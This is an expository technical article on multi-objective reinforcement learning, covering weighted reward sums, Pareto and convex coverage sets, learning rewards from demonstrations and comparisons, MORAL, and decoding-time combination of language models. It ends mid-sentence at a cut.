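# Learning several reward functions and the weights that combine them

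## Rewards, weights and policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a computer program, by trial and error. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total as large as possible. Most methods use a single reward function, but Ropke (2026) notes that this ignores the trade-offs in real decisions. A designer who cares about several things can instead use a reward function for each, multiply each function by a weight, and train the agent on the sum. To obtain the reward functions and weights, researchers try to infer them from what people do and what they say they prefer.

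### Returns and weighted sums

A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each available action in each situation. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and a trajectory is the record of the situations and actions in it. The return is the total reward that the agent collects over an episode. Researchers often discount it, multiplying a reward that arrives *k* steps later by γ^*k* for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Because most tasks involve chance, researchers usually score a policy by its expected return, which is the average return over many episodes.

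With several objectives there is a reward for each of them at every step, and the policy's score becomes a list, the return vector. In the notation of Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, slightly simplified, entry *i* of the vector for a policy π is

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

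where $r_i$ is the reward function for objective *i*, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step *t*.

Take a robot that can deliver parcels and can also help people it meets. Suppose it has just three policies to choose from, with these expected returns:

| Policy | Deliveries | Help given |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

Under A, the robot delivers all day without helping anyone, while under C it only helps. Under B, it makes 30 fewer deliveries than under A and gives 70% as much help as under C.

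A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. All three of these policies qualify. A fourth policy with returns (60, 0.5) would not, because B does better on both objectives. The return vectors of all the Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto front, and finding policies that cover the whole front is still a central goal of recent work such as *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026). Pareto-optimality does not rank A, B and C against each other, so choosing between them requires somebody to decide how much deliveries matter compared with help.

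The simplest way to express such a decision is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation:

$$r_{\mathbf w}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s,a), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The weights are non-negative numbers that sum to one, with one weight for each reward function. The set of all such weight vectors is the simplex, which is a line segment for two objectives and a triangle for three. Scaling the weights to sum to one doesn't change how they rank policies, since it multiplies them all by the same positive number. Because expected returns are computed by summing and averaging rewards, a policy's return under the combined reward is the weighted sum of the entries in its return vector. Anyone who knows the return vectors can therefore find the best policy for given weights with simple arithmetic and no further training.

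The policies that are best for at least one choice of weights form the convex coverage set. (Hayes and colleagues reserve that name for a subset that keeps at least one best policy for every choice of weights, but they note that researchers often don't distinguish the two sets.) As the weights vary across the simplex, the best policy stays the same over a range of weights and then switches at a breakpoint.

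### Why keep the objectives apart

An agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum of objectives is doing ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. A commenter on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, asked whether the multi-objective approach was anything more than this. The commenter also named two benefits that a single number cannot offer. A person can inspect the separate scores and can change the weights while the agent is running.

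Hayes and colleagues make a similar case from engineering practice. Someone who builds a single reward by hand typically guesses at some bonuses and penalties, trains the agent, looks at the result and guesses again. The guesses are hard to get right because outcomes need not depend on the weights in any simple way. Doubling the reward for power output in a power plant, for example, may not double the power. The engineer also ends up making a decision that belongs to somebody else, such as the government that has to balance flood risk against irrigation at a reservoir. Guessing at a single reward can also miss better policies. In a first study of clutch control in vehicles, one reward that mixed speed with smoothness gave acceptable results, but a later study tried several ways of combining the two objectives and found better policies.

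Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, have another reason to use several objectives. Peschl (2021), in *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, gives the example of a delivery robot that destroys whatever is in its way because that speeds up its deliveries. People follow many norms that they would never think to write into a reward function, and they disagree about some of them. Smith and colleagues argue that human moral and legal systems have never relied on a single objective, and that "human preferences" may not refer to any one thing. They also hope that objectives can limit one another: if an agent's reward counts autonomy as well as happiness, locking people in a pleasant cage scores badly. They concede that more objectives might make an agent's behaviour harder to predict, which seems a serious drawback for a safety method.

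### Demonstrations and comparisons

If nobody can write the reward functions down, the evidence for them has to come from people, mostly as demonstrations or pairwise comparisons. In a demonstration, a person performs the task, and the learner infers a reward function that would explain what the person did, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. In a pairwise comparison, a person picks the better of two trajectories.

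Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced what became a standard mathematical treatment of demonstrations. They wanted to learn what taxi drivers care about from their routes, using GPS traces of 25 drivers covering over 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. This is difficult because many reward functions fit any set of routes. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal. Drivers also make mistakes, so there may be no reward function that makes all the observed routes clearly better than the alternatives.

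Their way out was to model the probability of each whole route. Many probability distributions match the average features of the observed routes, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. Among these they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the one least committed to any particular route beyond what the match requires. The result is the maximum-entropy model, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

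$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{Z}, \qquad R(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t).$$

τ is a trajectory, *R*(τ) is the sum of the rewards along it, and *Z* is the sum of the exponentials over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two routes with the same reward are equally likely. If there are three routes, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the driver usually takes the best route but not always. Learning adjusts the reward function to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The formula holds for tasks in which each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues also multiply by the probabilities of the random events, an approximation they justify by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

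On trips held out of training, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72 per cent for a rule that always predicted the fastest route. The gain is real but not huge. Matching routes is also an easier test than recovering the drivers' true reward function, which nobody knows.

For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it through strengths. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 is the strength of item 1 divided by the sum of the two. Let the items be trajectories, write each strength as the exponential of a reward, and the formula becomes

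$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau_1))}{\exp(R(\tau_1)) + \exp(R(\tau_2))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1))}.$$

How likely the judge is to choose one trajectory over another depends only on the difference in their rewards. When the rewards are equal, the judge chooses each trajectory 50 per cent of the time. The judge chooses the better trajectory 73 per cent of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and 95 per cent of the time when it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues applied the model to pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They compared it to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate who will win.

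The two formulas look alike because both kinds of evidence can be treated as a choice from a set of options, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) do in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. The probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The formulas above set β to 1. For a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on the screen, and for a demonstration they are all the trajectories the person could have produced.

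Jeon and colleagues illustrate why the difference in the options matters with a robot that has to reach a goal near a rug. Suppose a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, and prefers the one that avoids the rug. This answer is evidence about the rug but not about the goal. A single demonstration is evidence about both, because the person could have gone somewhere else. But nobody lists everything a demonstrator could have done, and a learner that gets those options wrong may also get the reward wrong.

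Bradley–Terry is still commonly used, for instance in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026). Lambert describes it as a useful approximation of human preferences, which seems about right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out one weakness. Developers fit the reward function to predict comparisons but then use it to train an agent, and a function that predicts comparisons well enough may still produce a poor policy.

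### Reward functions, scales and weights

When several experts give demonstrations, or each objective has its own set of demonstrations, a learner can run inverse reinforcement learning on each set separately. A marginal reward function is the reward function recovered in this way for one expert or objective.

The phrase comes from Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues' *MORAL* (December 2021), which presents a method that learns reward functions from demonstrations and then learns their weights from comparisons. The paper uses the phrase in passing and doesn't define it. The phrase already occurs in Peschl's master's thesis, which he defended at Delft that October. It does not occur in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peschl's two-page abstract from May 2021, although the basic set-up is there, with a weight of λ on a learned reward and 1 − λ on a given one.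 The word "marginal" can mislead, because here it has neither its meaning in probability theory, where a marginal distribution is what remains after summing over the other variables, nor its meaning in economics, where a marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. "Separate reward function" would work just as well.

Having the marginal reward functions is not enough to train an agent. The full recipe is

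$$r(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{r_i(s,a)}{c_i},$$

and it has three unknowns: the reward functions $r_i$, their scales $c_i$ and their weights $w_i$. The reward function settles what counts as help in the first place. The scale settles how much help makes one unit. The weight settles how much a unit of help counts against a unit of deliveries.

The scale is the easiest of these to overlook. Parcels come in natural units, but a reward function inferred from demonstrations does not. Peschl found that the learning method in the thesis could return fundamentally different reward functions on different runs of the same task. Smith and colleagues list calibrating scales among the field's unsolved problems. Scales and weights also depend on each other, since doubling the numbers for one objective has the same effect on the sum as doubling its weight.

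The delivery robot shows how much this can matter. If deliveries and help each get a weight of one half, applied to the raw numbers, Policy A scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, Policy B scores 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 35.35, and Policy C scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Policy A has the highest score by a wide margin, even though the robot helps nobody under it.

The arithmetic is correct. Hayes and colleagues define a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective contributes to the total. Equal weights therefore count one parcel as much as one unit of help, which is the most help the robot can give under any of its policies. Measuring help in a different unit would change the numbers in the table but not what the robot does under each policy. A designer who picks weights of one half each, and so gets policy A, may not care about parcels and people equally.

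## How the weights determine the optimal policy

With equal weights, policy A was optimal for the delivery robot only because the numbers for parcels were much larger than those for help. For now, we can remove that effect by dividing each objective's returns by the largest return available for that objective (a later section discusses the choice of scale). With deliveries listed first, the return vectors become A = (1, 0), B = (0.7, 0.7) and C = (0, 1). The weights sum to one, so if deliveries have weight *w*, help has weight 1 − *w*.

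### Breakpoints

Policy A now scores *w*, policy C scores 1 − *w*, and policy B scores 0.7 whatever *w* is. So C is best when *w* is below 0.3, B is best between 0.3 and 0.7, and A is best above 0.7. Raising *w* from 0.31 to 0.69 doesn't change what the robot does, but raising it from 0.69 to 0.71 switches the robot from B to A, and it stops helping people entirely.

The same pattern holds in general. Write the best weighted return as a function of the weights:

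$$V(\mathbf w) = \max_\pi \sum_i w_i\, J_i(\pi).$$

For any one policy, the weighted return is linear in the weights, so with two objectives its graph is a straight line. *V* is the upper edge of all these lines, and it is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. To see why, take two weight vectors **w** and **w**′ and a mixture of them, *t***w** + (1 − *t*)**w**′. Let π be the best policy for the mixture. Its weighted return there is *t* times its return under **w** plus (1 − *t*) times its return under **w**′, and neither of those can exceed the best return for the weights in question. Therefore

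$$V(t\mathbf w + (1-t)\mathbf w') \le t\,V(\mathbf w) + (1-t)\,V(\mathbf w').$$

If the task has finitely many situations and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies (ones that never randomise), and at least one of them is optimal for any given weights. *V* therefore consists of flat pieces, and the breakpoints are the corners where they meet.

With two objectives, the slope of *V* at *w* is the chosen policy's deliveries minus its help. Because *V* is convex, this slope never falls as *w* increases. In the example it goes from −1 to 0 to 1. Raising the weight on an objective therefore never makes the best policy achieve less of it, provided that training finds that policy. But the policy may not change in proportion to the weight, and it may not change at all until the next breakpoint.

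*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) illustrates the effect of the weights with a guinea pig in a maze. On each run it can reach one of four stashes of food, which hold these amounts of hay and carrot: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). If the weights on hay and carrot sum to 1, the guinea pig should go to the first stash when the weight on hay is above 0.6, to the second when it is below 0.4, and to the third otherwise.

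Barrett and Narayanan also give an algorithm that finds the best policies for all weights at once. Ordinary value iteration works backwards through a task, computing the highest total reward obtainable from each situation. Their version keeps a set of return vectors for each situation instead of one number, discards the vectors that aren't best for any weights, and uses the rest to compute the sets for the previous step. They tried it on a small grid where an agent fetches two resources and has a 10 per cent chance of being robbed whenever it steps on one of two enemy squares. Six policies were each best for some non-negative weights on the three objectives. One was to fetch a single resource and avoid both enemies, and another was to walk through both enemies and fetch both resources. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of reward functions, and they expect the method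 to be manageable with about five or fewer.

### Policies that no weights select

Whatever the weights, the guinea pig never goes to the fourth stash, which has 0.7 of hay and 0.4 of carrot. That stash is Pareto-optimal, because no other stash offers at least as much of both foods. Its score is 0.4 + 0.3*w*, where *w* is now the weight on hay. The third stash always scores 0.6, which is higher until *w* reaches two-thirds, and by then the first stash scores higher than both. On a graph of hay against carrot, the fourth stash lies below the line that joins the first and third. The convex coverage set leaves out Pareto-optimal policies that lie below such a line.

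How much this matters depends on whether the agent may randomise. A guinea pig that goes to the third stash three times out of four, and to the first otherwise, averages 0.7 of hay and 0.45 of carrot. That beats the fourth stash, so the fourth stash is no longer Pareto-optimal if the agent may randomise.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved the general version in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They consider tasks with finitely many situations and actions, discounting and no time limit, and policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current situation. The set of return vectors that these policies achieve is convex, so any mixture of two achievable vectors is also achievable. For more than a decade, researchers had thought the set was irregular in shape, and this was a main reason to doubt that weighted sums could find every Pareto-optimal policy.

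Lu and colleagues point out that their result also follows from an older fact about how often a policy visits each situation. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, with later visits discounted. The return on each objective is then a sum of visits times rewards:

$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r_i(s,a).$$

The visits have to balance. The agent can only leave a situation as often as it starts there or arrives there, which gives one linear equation per situation:

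$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\, x(s,a),$$

where μ is the distribution of starting situations and *P* gives the probabilities of moving between situations. If two sets of visits satisfy these equations, so does their average. And any non-negative solution belongs to some policy, namely the one that takes action *a* in situation *s* with probability *x*(*s*, *a*) divided by the total visits to *s*. So there is a policy whose visits are the average of the other two policies' visits, and its returns are the average of their returns.

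Because the set is convex, every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some choice of weights. When all the weights are positive, any policy that is best for them is also Pareto-optimal, because a policy that did better on one objective without doing worse on any other would have a higher weighted sum.

Even if a policy is optimal for some weights, a learning algorithm using those weights may not find it. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot wants the point halfway between A and B, which is (0.85, 0.35). It is optimal only at *w* = 0.7, where policy A, policy B and every mixture of the two score the same. A learning algorithm could return any of them, and would probably return A or B because most algorithms favour deterministic policies. Almost all other weights lead to a corner, and nobody can set the remaining weights exactly. Lu and colleagues think that this is why weighted sums find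 so few policies in practice.

Their remedy is to give the agent a small bonus for randomness, usually measured by entropy, which is highest when the agent spreads its choices evenly. This gives exactly one best return vector for each choice of positive weights, and that vector moves smoothly as the weights change. Suppose the delivery robot draws one of its three policies each morning and receives a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy of the draw. The best probability for each policy is then proportional to exp(score/0.1). As *w* rises, the robot shifts gradually from B to A instead of switching abruptly. At *w* = 0.65 it draws A on 37 per cent of mornings and B on 61 per cent. At *w* = 0.7 it draws each about half the time, and at *w* = 0.75 it draws A on 62 per cent of mornings and B on 38 per cent.

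Lu and colleagues tested an algorithm built on this idea with four simulated walking and running bodies, and it outperformed three other weighted-sum methods on randomly drawn weights. But the largest bonus they tried lowered the one-legged hopper's final performance, because a bonus that large noticeably changed the problem the agent was solving.

### A compromise between experts

Peschl and colleagues also use an entropy bonus in MORAL, and it gives the weighted sum a second meaning. Each of their reward functions $r_i$ comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which gives the trajectories of expert *i* the distribution

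$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\, \mu(s_0) \prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\, \exp\big(r_i(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

To compare the agent with an expert they use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_\tau q(\tau) \log\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal, and large when *q* often produces trajectories that are rare under *p*.

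Theorem 3.1 of Peschl and colleagues concerns weights that are non-negative and sum to one. For such weights, the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_i w_i\, r_i(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big]$$

is also the policy that minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,p_i(\tau)\big).$$

The first expression is the weighted return plus an entropy bonus, because the average of −log π is the entropy of the agent's choices. The second is a weighted average of the agent's distances from the experts.

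The proof takes a few lines. Write out log π(τ) − log $p_i$(τ) for one trajectory. Both distributions contain the same starting probabilities and the same transition probabilities, so these cancel. What remains, averaged over the trajectories that the agent produces, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_i) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) - r_i(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] + \log Z_i.$$

Multiply by $w_i$ and add over the experts. Since the weights sum to one, the weighted copies of log π add up to exactly one log π:

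$$\sum_i w_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_i) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_i w_i r_i(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big] + \sum_i w_i\log Z_i.$$

The last term does not depend on the policy, and the rest is the first objective with a minus sign, so maximising one objective is the same as minimising the other.

For example, suppose two experts face a one-step task with two actions. One expert chooses between them with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other with probabilities (0.2, 0.8). Because the task has only one step, the logarithms of these probabilities can serve as the recovered rewards. With equal weights, the combined reward of the first action is ½ log 0.9 + ½ log 0.2, which is the logarithm of √(0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.424. The combined reward of the second action is the logarithm of √(0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.283. Rescaling 0.424 and 0.283 to sum to one gives the policy (0.6, 0.4).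 This is a geometric average of the experts' policies, whereas a plain average would be (0.55, 0.45).

Both averages minimise a weighted sum of KL divergences, but in opposite directions. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the geometric average minimises the weighted divergence from the compromise to the experts, and that the plain average minimises the weighted divergence from the experts to the compromise. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) states that any other compromise exceeds the geometric average's minimum by exactly its own KL divergence from the geometric average. In the example, the plain average (0.55, 0.45) is only slightly worse by this measure, with a weighted sum of 0.352 compared with 0.347 for the geometric average (0.6, 0.4).

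The two averages differ much more when an expert almost never does something. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends geometric averaging of forecasts partly because it gives more weight to such low probabilities. Suppose one expert steps on a vase 0.1 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent of the time. The plain average is 25 per cent, and the geometric average is about 3 per cent. A designer would want the lower figure if the first expert avoids vases on principle, but less so if that expert never had a reason to walk that way.

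When outcomes are partly random, the agent cannot produce every distribution over trajectories. The geometric average of the experts may give extra probability to lucky trajectories, which no policy can bring about at will. The best policy is then the one whose distribution is closest to that average. The theorem assumes that every reward function comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. If the designer adds a hand-written reward for the main task, the weighted KL divergence penalizes the agent for departing from the experts while it pursues that task.

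### Why the sum of the weights matters

Without an entropy bonus, the sum of the weights doesn't matter, because rescaling them all doesn't change the ranking of policies. With a bonus of fixed size, doubling the weights makes the rewards count for more relative to the entropy. If the weights sum to *S*, dividing the whole objective by *S* gives weights that sum to one and an entropy bonus multiplied by 1/*S*, a factor often called a temperature. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the best action. In the one-step example, weights of (½, ½) give the first action a probability of 0.6. Weights of (1, 1) raise that to 0.69 and weights of (5, 5) to 0.98, although the two experts count equally in every case.

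By contrast, doubling the weights doubles the weighted sum of KL divergences but leaves its minimum at (0.6, 0.4). So for weights of (1, 1) the two objectives in the theorem have different solutions, and the theorem fails.

Peschl and colleagues do not impose the condition in their experiments, where the weights can be any non-negative vector of length at most one. For example, the weights can be (0.7, 0.7), which sum to 1.4. They also list an entropy coefficient of 0.25, whereas the theorem uses 1. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining MORAL's goal than for describing exactly the policies it trained.

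Another solution is to add the same bonus to every objective's reward before weighting, as in the formula that Lu and colleagues use. The weights then multiply the bonus along with the rest of the reward, so their sum again has no effect on the optimal policy.

### Combining language models after training

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nothing in the process is random except the model's own choices, so here the geometric average is fully attainable. Developers who train a language model on a reward usually replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the model as it was before this training. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, they maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy for reward $R_i$ is

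$$\pi_i(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(R_i(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Now take one such model for each reward, raise its probabilities to the power $w_i$ and multiply:

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i R_i(x,y)/\beta\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. The weights must sum to one here too, because if they summed to two, the reference model would be squared. Anyone with one fully trained model per objective can therefore produce the best model for any such weights without further training.

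*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a practical method. At each step, the method raises each model's probability for each possible next token to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results across models, and picks the token with the highest product. A developer needs one training run per objective, rather than one for each set of weights. But the models must share a vocabulary of tokens and all run at once.

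They tested the method on an assistant with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, it earned 12.8 per cent more reward overall than averaging the models' internal parameters, which takes less computation. Retraining on the weighted sum still gave better trade-offs between harmlessness and humour. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps.

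The formula applies to complete responses, so using it token by token can give the wrong probabilities. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) gives a small example with two equally weighted models that write two-token responses. Both models start with token 0 three-eighths of the time and with token 1 five-eighths of the time. After token 0, both choose between two second tokens with equal probability. After token 1, one model gives the two second tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other reverses them. The geometric average over complete responses makes all four responses equally likely, so half of them should start with token 1. The token-by-token rule starts with token 1 five-eighths of the time, because it chooses the first token without accounting for how the models differ on the second.

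Kurennoy and colleagues study a correction that generates several complete responses and uses the probabilities recorded during generation to choose one. On problems small enough to compute exactly, adding a second candidate removed roughly 70 to 95 per cent of the average error, measured by KL divergence. However, the number of candidates needed can grow exponentially with response length. The formula also requires that each model be optimal for its own reward, which real training achieves only approximately.

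Training a single model on one weighted sum avoids these problems but gives up the flexibility. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares such a model with a system that keeps the varied reference model, learns the weights at the time of use, and then picks the best available response. It proves that the trained model does worse when its users care about a different weighting, provided that the best response differs between the two weightings and the KL penalty is weak enough.

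The delivery robot follows policy A if it is trained at *w* = 0.8 with no penalty. If the people around it turn out to want *w* = 0.5, policy A scores 0.5 where policy B would have scored 0.7, a loss of 0.2. On a graph of score against *w*, policy A is a straight line that touches the convex curve *V* at the training weights, and the loss is the gap between the line and the curve at the new weights. The loss is zero if the new weights, for instance *w* = 0.75, are on the same side of the breakpoint as the training weights.

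Gans's comparison somewhat favors the alternative. Any model that spreads its probability over several responses will fall short of a system that always picks the best one, whatever weights the model was trained for. A weaker penalty concentrates more of the model's probability on the responses that suit the training weights. The comparison also ignores the time and compute the alternative would need to search all the possible responses. Gans accepts that when generating and comparing many responses is slow or expensive, building the weights in during training can be the better choice.

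### Harsanyi's theorem and the alternatives

The economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) gives the best-known argument that the weighted sum is the right choice, not just a convenient one. Harsanyi was writing about people in a society, but the mathematics also applies to objectives. He assumed that each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, as does an impartial observer who judges for society. He also assumed that if every person is indifferent between two prospects, the observer is too. It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the people's utilities, plus a constant.

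By the second assumption, the observer's utility can depend only on the list *u* of everybody's expected utilities, so we can write it as *F*(*u*). If a fair coin decides between two prospects with lists *u* and *v*, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values in the two lists, so the new list is (*u* + *v*)/2. The observer also values prospects by their expected utility, so *F*((*u* + *v*)/2) must be halfway between *F*(*u*) and *F*(*v*). The same reasoning works for a coin with any bias, so *F* must be a weighted sum of everybody's expected utilities, plus a constant. The theorem does not determine the weights.

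Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the observer need not rank options by expected utility. If two people have an equal claim to something they cannot share, an equally weighted sum of their utilities is the same whether one of them is simply given it or a coin toss decides, yet many people would say the coin toss is fairer.

Another criticism of weighted sums is that they cannot express a preference for balance. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) describe a taxi with three time steps left before it has to recharge. It can give three rides in the neighbourhood where it starts, two in another neighbourhood after driving there, or one in each. The returns are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). No weights *w* and 1 − *w* make the balanced option optimal. Its weighted sum is always 1, so 3*w* and 2(1 − *w*) would both have to be at most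 1, which requires *w* to be at most one-third and at least one-half.

Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the returns, does select the balanced option, which scores 1 while the others score 0. It also selects policy B for the delivery robot. Using the raw parcel counts would not change that choice, because counting parcels in different units multiplies every policy's score by the same factor.

Lu and colleagues' convexity result helps with the complaint only if the designer cares about averages over many episodes rather than balance in every episode. A taxi that tosses a coin between the two extremes averages 1.5 rides in one neighbourhood and 1 in the other, which beats the balanced option, but on any given day one neighbourhood gets no taxi. Peng and colleagues score each episode separately and then average the scores, so the coin toss scores 0. Applying Nash welfare to the average returns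 instead would give it about 1.22.

Scoring each episode by a non-linear rule makes learning harder, because the best action depends on what the agent has already collected. Suppose the score is the product of two returns, and the agent can still earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it has earned nothing so far, the first option is better, with a score of 1 rather than 0. If it has already earned (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), so the second option is better, with a score of 100 rather than 11. Peng and colleagues therefore let the policy depend on the reward so far and the time left. Their algorithm is guaranteed to be near-optimal only when small changes in the returns cause small changes in the score, and its running time is reasonable only for a small, fixed number of objectives.

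Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, work with a family of rules for language models that runs from the weighted sum to the score on the worst objective:

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i\, r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1.$$

Setting *p* = 1 gives the weighted sum. As *p* approaches 0, the rule becomes a weighted geometric mean, and as *p* goes to minus infinity, it depends only on the worst objective. The product formula for combining trained models holds only at *p* = 1. Xiong and Singh avoid this restriction by defining a target set of acceptable returns and moving towards it in steps. Each step maximises an ordinary weighted sum, with weights that point from the current returns towards the target, so the product formula applies within each step. The weights the algorithm uses are then no longer the ones a person chose.

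Designers can also avoid weights by maximising one objective and setting a minimum for each of the others. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) does this for language models. Suppose the delivery robot must provide at least 0.5 of help on average. Its best plan is to follow policy B on five days out of seven and policy A on the other two, which gives exactly 0.5 of help and about 79 per cent of the maximum deliveries. Under a weighted sum, this plan is optimal only at *w* = 0.7, where it scores the same as A and B. A minimum may also be easier for people to state than a weight, but if they set several minimums too high, there may be no policy that meets them all.

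## What behaviour and preferences reveal about rewards and weights

Inferring the weights from a policy is harder than finding the best policy for given weights, because many weights can make the same policy optimal. The delivery robot follows policy B whenever its weight on deliveries is between the breakpoints 0.3 and 0.7, so somebody who watches it follow B learns only that the weight is in that range.

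Inverse reinforcement learning has had this difficulty from the start. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) begins by describing the set of all reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. The size of that set depends on what the learner already knows.

### Demonstrations when the rewards are known

Suppose the learner knows the reward functions and can compute every policy's return vector. If a demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ is optimal for the weights **w**, no other policy has a higher weighted return:

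$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(J_i(\pi_E) - J_i(\pi)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Each alternative policy gives one linear inequality on the weights. If the robot follows B, with returns (0.7, 0.7), the comparison with A gives 0.7 ≥ *w* and the comparison with C gives 0.7 ≥ 1 − *w*. With three objectives, the weights that satisfy all the inequalities usually form a polygon inside the triangle of possible weights. The weights must sum to one, which rules out the useless solution in which they are all zero.

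The remaining range of *w* matters only when the task changes, since B is optimal throughout it in the current task. Suppose a new route lets the robot follow a policy D with returns (0.9, 0.45). D beats B when *w* is above about 0.56, so a robot with *w* = 0.6 switches to D and a robot with *w* = 0.4 stays with B, although the two behaved identically before. An observer therefore learns more about a robot's weights by watching it in several tasks than by watching it repeat the same one.

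Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled for less than the weights. They wanted a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's weights are. The true reward in their set-up is a weighted sum of known features, which play the part of the separate reward functions here. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with any policy.
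2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most a small number ε.
4. Otherwise find the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Suppose the demonstrator follows B and the algorithm starts with C. B has 0.7 more deliveries than C and 0.3 less help, so the first weights are proportional to (0.7, −0.3). The algorithm limits the length of the weight vector but allows negative entries. The best policy for these weights is A. The weights that best separate B from both A and C are equal, and the best policy for equal weights is B. The margin is now zero, so the algorithm stops. It has found the right policy using equal weights, but the demonstrator's weight on deliveries could also be 0.31 or 0.69.

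The guarantee comes from matching return vectors. If the learner's return vector is within ε of the demonstrator's, then

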